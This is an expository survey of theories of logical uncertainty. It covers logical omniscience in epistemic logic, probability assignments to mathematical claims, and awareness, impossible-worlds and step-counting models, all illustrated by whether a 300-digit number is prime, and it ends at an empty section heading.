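# Approaches to reasoning under logical uncertainty: epistemic logics, metareasoning and probabilistic numerics compared

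## What logical uncertainty is and why standard theories exclude it

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Someone can know all the rules of arithmetic and still be unsure whether a large number is prime, or know every line of a program and still not know what it will print. More thinking would resolve this uncertainty. Empirical uncertainty is about how the world happens to be, and thinking alone can't resolve it. To learn yesterday's noon temperature in Chicago, for example, someone has to check a record.

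*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical from empirical uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which program the computer runs but is unsure of its output. If an unseen coin toss sets the input, the uncertainty is empirical, and the observer can resolve it only by looking at the coin. The uncertainty is logical if there is no coin and the observer has not had time to work out what the program computes, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even.

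In practice, people usually have both kinds of doubt at once. *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, argues that empirical reasoning itself depends on logical knowledge. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising opinions in the light of evidence, requires the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true, and a reasoner must know what the hypothesis implies to supply it. A physicist therefore cannot begin to test a theory against evidence if nobody can solve its equations to find out what it predicts.

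### Is N prime?

Someone chooses 300 digits at random and writes them out as a number N. A quick check rules out 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors. Is N prime?

All of N is on the page, so the answer is fixed and no further observation bears on it. Which number would come up was an empirical question only before anyone saw the digits. Still, a sensible person who had to bet on the answer would not offer even odds.

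The prime number theorem gives the density of primes: around a large number x, roughly one whole number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near 10^300, the upper limit for numbers of this length, ln x is about 691, so about one number in 691 is prime, or 0.14%. The four divisions improve on that. Half of all whole numbers are even, and at this size no even number is prime, so ruling out 2 leaves the same primes among half as many candidates and doubles their share. Two thirds of all numbers survive division by 3, which multiplies the share by 3/2. In the same way 5 contributes a factor of 5/4 and 7 a factor of 7/6:

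2 × 3/2 × 5/4 × 7/6 = 4.375

Dividing 4.375 by 691 gives about 0.63%, or odds of roughly 157 to 1 against.

This figure is useful even though it describes N's neighbours, and N itself either is prime or isn't. Among 10,000 numbers that pass the same four checks, about 63 will be prime, so someone who bet on each at odds based on 50% would lose a great deal of money to someone who used 0.63%. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this part of good reasoning: where a reasoner has nothing better to go on, the probability of a claim should match the rate at which similar claims are true. They add that the requirement is hard to state formally. In this example, the difficulty is that "similar" changes its meaning as the calculation proceeds. If 11 and 13 also fail to divide N, the class of similar numbers shrinks and the estimate rises to about 0.75%. If no prime below a million divides N, it is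 about 3.6%. A computer running a modern primality test would bring it very close to 0 or 1 within seconds. All these changes come from calculation, so two people with exactly the same observations can reasonably assign N different probabilities of being prime because one of them has done more arithmetic.

### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge and belief. Its basic form has no numbers, so it cannot express a probability such as 0.63%. A more serious limitation is that the standard version cannot represent a reasoner who understands arithmetic but does not know whether N is prime.

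The modern subject began with a work by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), and took its lasting shape from Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Hintikka explained knowledge through possible worlds. A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be, and an agent's information rules some worlds out and leaves others in. The knowledge operator K then has a short definition:

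Kφ is true in a world w if and only if φ is true in every world compatible with the agent's information in w.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zoe can hear a yard but cannot see it. A hen in the yard never stops clucking, and if there is a dog, it never barks. There are four possible worlds: hen and dog, hen only, dog only, and neither. The clucking rules out the last two. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so Zoe knows there is a hen. Only one contains a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog. Looking over the fence would rule out one more world and tell her. This is a very natural way to represent empirical uncertainty.

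Now put logic in place of the hen. Suppose the agent knows φ and also knows that φ implies ψ. Then φ is true in every world still open, and so is the implication. Every world is consistent and complete, so ψ is true in every open world as well, and by the definition the agent knows ψ. Logicians write this as an axiom,

K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ),

and describe it as closure of knowledge under implication. A second rule follows just as quickly. A logical truth holds in all worlds whatever, hence in all the worlds that the agent has not ruled out, hence the agent knows it. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, define the resulting problem by these two features: agents know all tautologies, and they know all the logical consequences of what they know. The usual name for it is logical omniscience.

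The reasoner knows the axioms of arithmetic and knows which number N is. A finite calculation from those axioms proves either that N is prime or that it is not. By closure, the reasoner knows the result of each step, including the last, and so cannot be uncertain about whether N is prime.

Two simple changes to the model fail to solve the problem. The first is to treat "N is prime" as a bare fact with no internal structure, like the dog in the yard, and draw one world where it holds and one where it fails. The reasoner would then be ignorant of whether N is prime, but the fact would have no connection with multiplication, so the model could not represent why dividing N by 11 has any bearing on it. Restoring that connection would remove the ignorance. The second is to change which worlds count as open from which. Many principles about knowledge depend on that choice, such as the principle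 that whoever knows something knows that she knows it, but closure under implication holds in every model of this kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes explicit. Anyone who wants to model agents that miss consequences has to change the definition of K or the notion of a world, and logicians have since built weakened knowledge operators in both ways.

Halpern and Pucella grant that the idealisation is often harmless. Their examples of where it does harm are mostly computational. Security researchers want to reason about adversaries who cannot factor a large composite number, but an agent who knows all the consequences of arithmetic already knows the factors. In a model with such agents, every cipher that depends on the difficulty of factoring is broken. Game theorists may want to study what players do when an equilibrium is hard to compute, but an omniscient player would have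 no difficulty computing it.

The formalism is right if Kφ means that the agent's information settles φ, because that information does settle whether N is prime. But the formalism leaves out whether the agent has worked out the answer, which is what matters for a person working with pencil and paper.

### Why a theorem must have probability 1

One of probability theory's most elementary rules is an obstacle to using it for the 0.63%, even though the theory allows values between 0 and 1. The rule is that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). It is hard to dispute, because B holds in every case where A holds.

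Garrabrant and colleagues apply the rule to a mathematical truth. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose B is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies B, because in mathematics a true statement follows from anything. So a reasoner who obeys the rule must be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same argument, "N is prime" must have probability 1 if N is prime and 0 if it is not, which rules out a probability of 0.63%.

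The problem has the same source as in epistemic logic. In one of the standard foundations of probability theory, developed by the statistician Leonard J. Savage, an event is a set of states of the world, and a state is a description that leaves out nothing relevant. Suppose every state respects arithmetic. If "N is prime" is true, it holds in every state, so it has probability 1 and is the same event as "1 + 1 = 2". If it is false, it holds in no state and has probability 0.

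A reasoner who keeps both the 0.63% and the rule can be led to an absurd conclusion. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* shows this for a remote digit of π, and the argument carries over to N. Suppose N is in fact composite. Then "N is prime" is a mathematical falsehood, and in classical logic a falsehood implies every statement, including the statement that the reasoner is about to receive a billion dollars. Since the rule makes a statement at least as probable as anything that implies it, she must give the billion dollars a probability of at least 0.63%, which makes the prospect worth at least 6.3 million dollars. The argument is slightly unfair, because she could only notice the implication by first finding out that N is composite, and she would then give up the 0.63%. This suggests applying the rule only to implications she has actually noticed.

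### Good's amendment and Savage's doubt

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed that repair before most of the literature on the subject was written, in a section of less than a page in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). The book treats probability as the logic of degrees of belief, a method for extending a person's judgments and checking them for contradictions. Good considered the statement that the millionth digit of π is a 7. By his own theorems, its probability is 1 or 0. Since nobody had calculated the digit, he found it natural, at least for betting, to say about 1/10. He wrote that his theory, "in common with most other theories, forces us to reject this judgment."

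Good amended the axiom about equivalent statements so that two statements must have equal probabilities if "you", the person whose beliefs are in question, have *seen* that they are equivalent. This makes the theory depend on time. A theorem has probability 1 once someone has proved it from what is certain. When a contradiction is found in a set of beliefs, the beliefs are *now* unreasonable, but this doesn't imply that they were unreasonable earlier. Good thought the rest of his theory would hold much as before, but he gave no proof.

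He also insisted that the matter was practical. Chess players and applied mathematicians constantly save time by treating something as true because it is very likely. His example was assuming that a term of a convergent sequence is close to the limit because the last three terms are close to one another. This is reasonable but can fail badly. After a thousand terms of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, the last two totals differ by a millionth, but the sum is still about a thousandth short of its limit, a gap a thousand times larger. Anyone who stops there has an opinion about the remaining error, which more computing would reduce, and that opinion can be better or worse founded.

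The amendment solves only part of the problem. It allows 1/10 but gives no reason to prefer 1/10 to 9/10. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection to all proposals that suspend the rule until somebody has proved the implication, because they leave open how to assign probabilities in the meantime. For N, Good's theory would allow 0.63%, but the amended axiom alone would also allow 40% until the person saw the connection with the density of primes.

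In a footnote to *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) remarked that a person whose behaviour is logical "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions". He concluded that the mathematician George Pólya's programme for a theory of the probability of conjectures could not lead to a truly formal theory, though he noted that Bruno de Finetti, another founder of the subjective view of probability, seemed more hopeful. Yet Savage's own list of things a person might be uncertain about includes the decimal expansion of π, along with rotten eggs and coin tosses. He called the π example "a little anomalous" because a person could in principle find out everything about π by thinking hard enough.

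Savage recognized that his theory could be followed only in principle, since nobody could plan even a picnic by considering every possible policy in every possible state of the world. He returned to the subject in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), where he considered the effort of thinking. To comply fully with the theory, someone with money riding on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit even when doing so costs more than the prize, so in that case the theory recommends the worse choice. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, but suspected that the attempt would end in paradox. In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that a formal theory could accommodate mathematical uncertainty.

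### Four questions

Later work on the problem has gone in several directions, partly because researchers wanted different things from a solution. Epistemic logicians want a formalism for what the reasoner knows, in which she can know the axioms and that 7 does not divide N, but not yet know whether N is prime.

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computation to carry out next and when to stop. Research on it starts from Savage's worry about the effort that computation takes. The reasoner could divide N by 11, run a full primality test, or place the bet now, and the best choice depends on the stakes and on how much effort each step takes.

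Probabilistic numerics treats a numerical calculation as a kind of statistical inference and returns a probability distribution over the unknown answer. It is used to estimate the error in a numerical answer, so it is not usually applied to whether a single number is prime. Estimating the density of primes is closer to its usual use. The expected number of primes between two large limits is the integral of 1/ln t between them. A computer evaluates that function at finitely many points, and, as with Good's convergent sequence, the user wants to know how far the result may lie from the true value.

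The most ambitious programme tries to assign probabilities to all mathematical statements at once, such as the probability that N is prime, given the thinking done so far. Its best-known result is the logical inductor, a computable sequence of probabilities that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues, who designed it, acknowledge that the algorithm does not select what to reason about. A reasoner who got the 0.63% from such an algorithm would still need another way to decide whether dividing by 11 was worth the effort.

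## Knowledge operators for agents who miss consequences

Epistemic logicians want to describe exactly what an agent knows and does not know, including what she knows about others' knowledge. They want a formula for a situation such as "Eve has intercepted the message, and Alice does not know whether Eve can read it", and rules for working out what follows. Possible worlds work well for this as long as the facts are ordinary ones.

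Suppose that Zoe, who listens for the hen, sometimes wears earplugs. Today she has left them out, so she and her neighbour both hear the hen, but the neighbour does not know whether Zoe is wearing earplugs. Three worlds describe the situation: a hen and no earplugs (the actual world), a hen and earplugs, and earplugs but no hen. The neighbour cannot tell which of the first two worlds is actual. Both contain a hen, so the neighbour knows that there is a hen. But in the second world Zoe could not tell whether there was a hen, so the neighbour does not know that Zoe knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this model in abstract form and points out that it needs both worlds with a hen because they differ in what Zoe knows, even though the yard is the same in both.

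Logicians define group knowledge in the same way. A group's distributed knowledge is what its members would know if they pooled their knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

With arithmetic the method breaks down, because logical omniscience extends to groups: if N is prime, every group has common knowledge that it is.

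Halpern and Pucella compare four repairs in a common notation. A model has a set W of ordinary worlds and a set W′ of worlds that the agent considers possible. In the standard version, Kφ is true when φ is true at every world in W′. Suppose that N is prime and that the agent, Alice, has done only the four small divisions. The test for each repair is whether it makes "Alice knows that N is prime" false, and why.

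### Four definitions of K

The bluntest repair makes no use of worlds in defining knowledge. The modeller attaches to each world w a list C(w) of formulas and stipulates:

Kφ is true in w if and only if φ is in C(w).

The syntactic approach represents what an agent knows as a list of formulas. If Alice's list contains "7 does not divide N" but not "N is prime", she does not know that N is prime. When a primality test shows her that N is prime, the modeller adds that formula to her list.

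Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept the worlds and added a filter in 1988. Each world now comes with a set A(w) of formulas of which the agent is aware, and

Kφ is true in w if and only if φ is true throughout W′ and φ is in A(w).

A model with a single world w is enough to describe Alice's situation. N is prime in w, but "N is prime" is missing from A(w), so her information implies the answer without her having it. Fagin and Halpern call everything her information implies implicit knowledge, and the part that is also in A(w) explicit knowledge. The computer scientist Hector Levesque first drew this distinction for belief in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984). Kubono and Tojo (2025) give an everyday example in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic*, where a woman reading a cookbook knows the colour of her phone only implicitly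 until somebody asks her about it.

Whether Alice knows that N is prime depends on what "aware" means, which the definition leaves open. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Halpern and Rêgo (2018) mention two readings. An agent may be aware of a formula if she is familiar with all the basic statements in it, or if she can compute its truth value within a time t. Alice understands "N is prime" and may be betting on it, so on the first reading she is aware of the formula and therefore knows that N is prime. Only the second reading implies that she doesn't know it, because she can't compute its truth value within t.

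Familiarity matters when agents reason about one another. An investor may give his money to a broker because he knows that the broker is aware of things he is not. He cannot name any of them, since naming one would make him aware of it. Halpern and Rêgo add quantifiers over formulas, so that they can write "the investor knows that there is some x of which the broker is aware and he is not". This can be true even if there is no particular x about which the investor knows this.

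The third repair keeps the definition of K but enlarges W′, so that Alice may consider worlds possible that break the laws of logic or arithmetic. N is prime in one world she considers possible and composite in another. The second world is impossible, but she cannot tell. "N is prime" is therefore not true throughout W′, so she does not know that N is prime. In Halpern and Pucella's version, the modeller lists the formulas true in each impossible world, and the list need not be consistent or complete.

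Hintikka defended "impossible possible worlds" in 1975 using models devised by the logician Veikko Rantala. These models treat a quantified sentence as a game in which a defender draws individuals from an urn for "some" and a challenger draws them for "every". The urn's contents never change in an ordinary world, but in an impossible one individuals may disappear between draws, and an agent who cannot think far enough ahead will not notice.

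An example adapted from Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, has two people. Ann knows herself and Bob, while Bob knows only himself, so "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" is false. The challenger shows this by drawing Bob, which forces the defender to reply with Bob, and then drawing Ann, whom Bob does not know. If Ann is no longer in the urn by the third draw, the challenger has no winning move and the sentence is true. An agent who can follow only two draws would take this world for an ordinary one.

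Jago shows that agents in urn models still know every tautology of propositional logic, however long, and every propositional consequence of what they know. Sentences without quantifiers require no draws, so the agent can't overlook anything in them. He also doubts that the number of draws measures an agent's competence. A mathematician who proves a theorem that takes n draws to spell out would count as competent at that level, and would then automatically know unrelated theorems that take n − 1. Similarly, "No two numbers above 1 multiply to give N" takes two draws to spell out whether N is 7 or has 300 digits, although it is much harder to check for the larger number.

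Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed the remaining repair in 1994. They give the agent an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" to any formula, and

Kφ is true if and only if the algorithm answers "Yes" to φ.

If Alice's algorithm divides by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and then stops, it answers "?" to "N is prime", so she does not know that N is prime. If the algorithm runs a full primality test instead, it answers "Yes" and she does know. The definition does not require the algorithm to be right. If it answers "Yes" to "n is prime" whenever n divides 2ⁿ − 2, it accepts every prime but also 341, which is 11 × 31, so an agent using it would "know" that 341 is prime. Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm sound if it answers "Yes" only to formulas that are true throughout W′ and "No" only to formulas that are false somewhere in W′, while the answer "?" implies nothing about the formula.

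### One small model for all of them

These definitions are equally powerful in one sense, though they look very different. For any finite set F of formulas and any consistent description of the facts, each of the four approaches has a model containing a world in which those facts hold and the agent knows exactly the formulas in F. Halpern and Pucella set out this theorem and credit it to earlier work by Heinrich Wansing and by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi.

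The proof takes a single ordinary world w in which the facts hold, and completes the model in one of four ways:

- In the syntactic approach, the list C(w) is F.
- In the awareness approach, A(w) is F and W′ is empty. With no worlds in W′ there is no counterexample to any formula, so every formula counts as true throughout W′ and the filter decides everything.
- In the impossible-worlds approach, W′ contains one impossible world, in which the formulas in F are true and no others.
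- In the algorithmic approach, the algorithm answers "Yes" to the formulas in F and to nothing else.

This helps in describing real people, because some model fits Alice's knowledge of arithmetic exactly, however patchy it is. But there is also a model for every absurd combination of knowledge and ignorance. F could consist of "N is prime" and "N is not prime". It could consist of only "N is prime and N is odd", so that Alice knows the conjunction without knowing either half. If F is empty, she does not even know that if N is prime, then N is prime.

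A law about knowledge is valid only if it holds in all models, and no such law does when F can be any set of formulas. For example, an agent who knows φ need not know that she knows it, because F may contain only φ. Halpern and Pucella prove that the valid formulas are exactly those of ordinary propositional logic, with each formula Kφ treated as an unanalysed statement. In the standard model, Alice knows everything that follows from what she knows, whereas the repaired models, without further restrictions, allow no inference from one piece of her knowledge to another.

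The proof for awareness depends on a W′ with no worlds in it, and the proof for impossible worlds on a W′ with no ordinary ones. A natural restriction is that the agent must consider at least one ordinary world possible. (Some such condition becomes unavoidable once the model includes probabilities, which need at least one world to fall on.) Everything that Alice knows is then true in that ordinary world, so her knowledge has to be consistent. Halpern and Pucella express this as an axiom,

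¬(Kφ₁ ∧ … ∧ Kφₙ) whenever φ₁, …, φₙ cannot all be true together,

where "cannot" takes for granted that whatever an agent knows is true. Alice can no longer know both that N is prime and that N is not prime. Nor can she know both that she knows N to be prime and that N is not prime.

Impossible-worlds models also restore the principle that if Alice knows that she knows φ, then she knows φ. This can fail in awareness models, because the formulas she is aware of may vary from one world to another. If she considers every ordinary world possible, including the actual one, then Kφ → φ is valid again in both approaches, and no further axiom about knowledge is valid.

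Knowledge is still not closed under implication in any of these models. Alice can know φ and know that φ implies ψ without knowing ψ, even when the step is trivial. The restriction keeps her from contradiction, and in its stronger form from error, but it does not give her any ability to reason. With the restriction, the four approaches are also no longer equivalent. Whether Kφ holds in a syntactic or algorithmic model does not depend on W′, so a syntactic model's list of known formulas can still contain a contradiction that an awareness model now excludes.

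Halpern and Pucella show that for restricted awareness models and impossible-worlds models of this kind, deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete, so it is only as hard as the corresponding problem for propositional logic. A computer can check a proposed model quickly, but nobody knows a fast method for finding one in every case. The proof uses the fact that any formula that has a model has one with at most three worlds, so a computer can guess the model and check it in time proportional to the formula's length. This result describes the modeller's computation and has no bearing on how much Alice can compute. It also doesn't extend to a language with Halpern and Rêgo's quantifiers, which the investor example needed, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether a formula in that language is valid.

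### Where the ignorance comes from

One fair criticism is that these models record Alice's ignorance without explaining it. "N is prime" is missing from her list because the modeller left it off. Halpern and Pucella accept much of this criticism. Anyone who uses a list, an awareness filter, a set of impossible worlds or an algorithm has to explain where it comes from. Halpern and Pucella also repeat an earlier verdict that the syntactic approach is only a representation of knowledge.

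Jago makes a similar objection to impossible worlds. The logician Max Cresswell had suggested that nothing impossible happens in these worlds, and that words such as "not" and "and" merely have different meanings there. Jago replies that first-year students can easily tell a normal use of "and" from a deviant one, so they could rule out all such worlds and would therefore know every tautology, which they do not. He thinks that Cresswell's approach can be amended to avoid its worst consequences, but that it then becomes a model of knowledge as a set of sentences, which is more or less the list described earlier.

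Halpern and Pucella recommend asking, for each application, why the agent misses consequences, and choosing a model to suit. Sometimes the agent lacks a concept. The modeller can then specify which basic statements the agent has never considered and exclude every formula that contains one of them. Because these few choices determine every exclusion, this is a real explanation of what the agent misses. According to Halpern and Pucella, all the standard treatments in economics amount to models of this type.

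In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) apply the idea to ignorance itself and distinguish several kinds. Alice is ignorant *whether* N is prime if she considers both answers possible. She is ignorant of an *unknown truth* if N is prime and she considers it possible that it is not. If she moved from odds of 157 to 1 against N being prime to a firm conviction that N is composite, and N is in fact prime, her ignorance would be *disbelieving*. The formula ¬Kφ does not distinguish these cases, and no formula built from K can define disbelieving ignorance on unrestricted models of the standard kind.

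They then add a condition about topics, using an example adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England knew that he could avoid a war with France, but had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war, and either it can avoid nuclear war or it cannot". Yet it would be odd to say that William knew the longer statement. In Kubyshkina and Petrolo's models, each statement has a topic as well as a set of worlds where it is true, and an agent who does not grasp the topic is ignorant whether the statement holds, even if it is a tautology. (Disbelieving ignorance works the other way, since nobody can be convinced of a falsehood on a topic she does not grasp.)

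Logical omniscience can then be restated as the claim that an agent who is not ignorant of φ is not ignorant of anything that follows from φ. Part of this claim fails even without topics, for an uninteresting reason. Alice knows that a contradiction does not hold, so she is not ignorant whether it does. But a contradiction implies every statement, including that it is raining, and she may be ignorant whether it is raining. Without topics, she still cannot be ignorant whether a tautology holds, or be ignorant of one statement but not of an equivalent one. Adding topics makes both possible, but an agent who grasps the topic of a theorem is still never ignorant whether it is true. Topics can therefore explain William III's ignorance but not Alice's, because she knows what a prime is.

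Kubono and Tojo use a geometry problem to find a gap in Fagin and Halpern's account of missing concepts. Two students have to say whether an angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. The proof needs the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two remote interior angles. Student b has not thought of this theorem, so she is also unaware of an intermediate result, that two of the angles add up to 60 degrees. She implicitly knows the answer, because she implicitly knows all the premises and implicit knowledge is closed under implication. She is also aware of the answer as a possibility, because the question mentions it. By Fagin and Halpern's definition she therefore knows it explicitly, although she has no way to reach it.

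Kubono and Tojo's remedy is to treat two worlds as indistinguishable to an agent if they differ only in statements she is unaware of. Their model of the exam has three worlds. In the actual world, both the intermediate result and the answer are true. In the second, the answer is true but the intermediate result is false. Student b cannot tell this world from the actual one, because she has never considered the intermediate result. Neither student can tell the second world from the third, in which the angle is not 30 degrees. To know a statement explicitly, an agent must be aware of it, and it must be true in every world she can reach through a chain of worlds in which she cannot tell each from the next. Student b can reach the third world in two steps, so she does not know the answer. Student a is aware of everything relevant and can reach only the actual world, so she knows the answer.

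Under the new definition, b fails because she lacks the theorem. But an agent who is aware of all the basic statements still explicitly knows everything she implicitly knows, and Kubono and Tojo say they leave limits on computation aside. Their example is a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate. Alice is in the same position, because she has every concept she needs but has not worked out the consequences.

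For agents who have not worked out the consequences of what they know, Halpern and Pucella recommend an explicit algorithm where the modeller has one. Their main example is a standard model of an eavesdropper, due to Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. The eavesdropper can split a message into its parts and decrypt one whose key he has, but he cannot break a cipher. Suppose he intercepts a message m encrypted with key k₂, and also k₂ itself encrypted with key k₁. If he has k₁, he can decrypt k₂ and then m, so the algorithm returns "Yes" for m. Without k₁, the algorithm finds no derivation of m. What the eavesdropper knows follows from his rules and the messages he has seen, so the modeller does not have to decide it case by case. This largely answers the complaint about unexplained ignorance, though the model still assumes that the cipher is hard to break.

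Sometimes the algorithm an agent uses is irrelevant. If Alice wonders whether Eve has decrypted a message and does not care how, Halpern and Pucella suggest a model in which Eve is aware of the message's content in some worlds and unaware of it in others. This model does not explain why Eve succeeds or fails.

Impossible worlds are arguably the best way to model a person who does not know whether a number is prime. An awareness model correctly implies that Alice does not know that N is prime, but only because she cannot compute it. N is prime in the model's only world, so nothing represents her thought that N might be composite. An algorithmic model would turn "Alice knows that N is prime" into "Alice knows that N is prime according to this particular test", although she may have no particular test in mind. An impossible-worlds model has one world for each answer, so it represents both answers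 as possible from her point of view, and it also allows her to know that she does not know which is correct.

Halpern and Pucella admit that earlier work does little to explain where the impossible worlds come from, even in a simple case such as how Alice, who understands multiplication, can imagine a world in which a composite number has no factors. They propose that people describe worlds by a recipe, without building them in detail, and remove the ones that fail a quick check. Someone who wants to know which of three numbers are prime starts with eight worlds, one for each combination of prime and composite. All eight survive at first because the recipe does not connect the label "prime" with multiplication. If a calculation then shows that one number is prime and another composite, two worlds remain. A quick check would settle that 3 is prime, but not that 2^24036583 − 1 is, a number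 with more than seven million digits.

They use a set of rules about who may do what to show that the recipe also works outside arithmetic. One rule permits female students to play sports, and another forbids female faculty members from playing. A user who generates worlds by applying the rules mechanically will include one in which a woman is both a student and a faculty member, so she both may and may not play. This impossible world results from applying the rules without checking whether they conflict, so nobody has to add it by hand.

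In the case of N, the worlds show which answers Alice still considers open, and the check explains why they are open, as the algorithm did for the eavesdropper. Halpern and Pucella suggest giving the check more resources to represent an agent who thinks for longer and recognises more worlds as impossible. They do not say how much thinking it takes to remove a particular world, or in what order the worlds are removed. A static model cannot represent this, because it describes what Alice knows at a single moment, either before or after she divides N by 11.

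## Logics that count steps and resources

Alice learns something when she divides the 300-digit number N by 11, and the division takes effort. A logic that recorded both would describe how she moves from one state of mind to the next. Most logicians who have built such a logic started from a problem about far easier inferences.

Suppose that 11 does divide N, and that Alice believes four things:

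- p: the alternating sum of N's digits (first minus second plus third, and so on) is 22.
- p → q: if the alternating sum is 22, it is a multiple of 11.
- q → r: if the alternating sum is a multiple of 11, then 11 divides N.
- r → s: if 11 divides N, then N is composite.

Three uses of modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and A → B to B, take her from these beliefs to s. She may well not have reached s yet, but if someone asked her whether the alternating sum was a multiple of 11, she should be able to say yes at once. The philosophers Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* (2019), treat this as a test of logical competence. They fix a set of inference rules and a number n, and call a consequence trivial for an agent if she can derive it from her beliefs in at most n steps.

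### Why easy steps add up

Stipulating that Alice already believes everything that follows from her beliefs in one step would make her competent, but it would also make her omniscient again, at least about whatever her rules can prove. She would believe q. Since r follows from q in one step, she would also believe r, and by the same argument s. The argument holds even for a proof with a million steps, as long as each step is easy.

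Without the stipulation, there must be some easy step whose premises Alice believes but whose conclusion she does not. Bjerring and Skipper point out that this dilemma arises for any account of belief, not just those based on possible worlds. Rasmussen had accepted the consequence in 2015, arguing that the knowledge of an agent with limited resources cannot be expected to obey any closure principle except the trivial one that whoever knows φ knows φ.

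Impossible worlds make the difficulty worse. David Lewis wrote in a letter that he could reason about subtly impossible situations and reject blatantly impossible ones, but did not understand the distinction. Bjerring's *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (2013) tries to make it precise by defining an impossible world as blatant if a single inference step is enough to expose a contradiction in it. A competent but limited reasoner should be able to rule out the blatant impossible worlds, leaving only the subtle ones open to her. Bjerring proved that there are no subtle impossible worlds if every world settles every sentence as true or false.

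Alice's chain shows why. A world in which her four beliefs are true and N is nevertheless prime must settle q. If q is false, then p and p → q are both true, and one use of modus ponens exposes the contradiction. If q is true and r is false, the next link fails in the same way, and if both are true, the last link fails. One step is always enough because a complete world settles every intermediate result. Bjerring's general proof uses a standard lemma: if a set of sentences contains exactly one of A and ¬A for every A, and respects the truth table of every conditional, then all its sentences can be true together. An inconsistent world must therefore violate one of these conditions for some sentences, and a competent agent can spot the violation in one step.

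The theorem does not apply to worlds that leave some sentences undecided. A world that contains Alice's four beliefs and "N is prime", but leaves q and r undecided, does not yield a contradiction in one step. But if Alice considers that world possible, she does not believe q, because q is not true there. If the modeller closes the world under easy steps to give her that belief, q leads to r, r leads to s, and the world then contains a blatant contradiction.

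After his paper on urn models, Jago tried to soften the dilemma. He accepted that every limited agent misses some trivial consequence of what she knows, but argued that it is never determinate which one. He compared the problem to the paradox of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Bjerring and Skipper reply with an artificial agent that stores p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, and can apply modus ponens only once. The only trivial consequence of what it stores is p₂, which it does not store, so what it has missed is determinate. The example works well for a program with a readable memory, but is less convincing for people, whose beliefs nobody can list so exactly.

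### What Alice can come to believe

Bjerring and Skipper's own solution separates what Alice believes from what she can infer. They write Bφ for "the agent believes φ" and add an operator for reasoning:

⟨n⟩Bφ: after some n steps of reasoning, the agent believes φ.

Their model keeps the impossible-worlds definition of belief, but lets reasoning add sentences to the impossible worlds. An n-expansion of an impossible world keeps all its sentences and may add others, each of which follows from the original ones in at most n steps. A possible world already contains all its consequences, so it doesn't change. ⟨n⟩Bφ is true if each open world has an n-expansion in which φ is true.

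Suppose two worlds are accessible to Alice. One is the actual world, where N is composite. The other is the impossible world just described, which contains her four beliefs and "N is prime" but nothing about q or r.

| Steps of reasoning | Sentences added to the impossible world | What Alice can newly believe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | nothing |
| 1 | q | the alternating sum is a multiple of 11 |
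| 2 | q, r | 11 divides N |
| 3 | q, r, s | N is composite |

After three steps the impossible world contains both "N is prime" and "N is composite", which the model allows. Alice believes "N is composite" because it is true in both open worlds, but she does not believe "N is prime", because it is false in the actual world.

The main theorem concerns how the steps add up. If φ₁, …, φₖ together yield ψ in n steps, then

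⟨m₁⟩Bφ₁ ∧ … ∧ ⟨mₖ⟩Bφₖ → ⟨m₁ + … + mₖ + n⟩Bψ.

Alice reaches q after one step and has q → r from the start, so she reaches r after 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 steps and s after 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. If all the m's are 0, the theorem replaces the closure axiom of standard epistemic logic. Under the theorem she is able to believe what follows from her beliefs, whereas under the axiom she already believes it. If Alice can manage one step at a time, she passes the test for q and is not faulted for missing s. As n grows without limit, the ability extends to everything her rules can prove, so ideal reasoners are a limiting case. *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, also by Skipper and Bjerring, extends limited inference to degrees of belief.

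The sum in the theorem is only an upper bound. Suppose two results each take one further step from q, and a final conclusion combines them. Each result takes two steps in total, so the theorem's bound for the conclusion is five. Alice needs only four, since she can derive q once and use it for both results.

More awkwardly, the definition can also count too few steps. Suppose Alice believes that if 11 divides N then N is composite, and that if 13 divides N then N is composite. In one open world 11 divides N and in the other 13 does, but she does not believe either one. "N is composite" follows in one step inside each world, so the model implies that Alice can believe it after one step. But no single rule derives this from her beliefs, and the model does not count the argument by cases that she needs to reach it.

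### Clocks, realizations and the price of a rule

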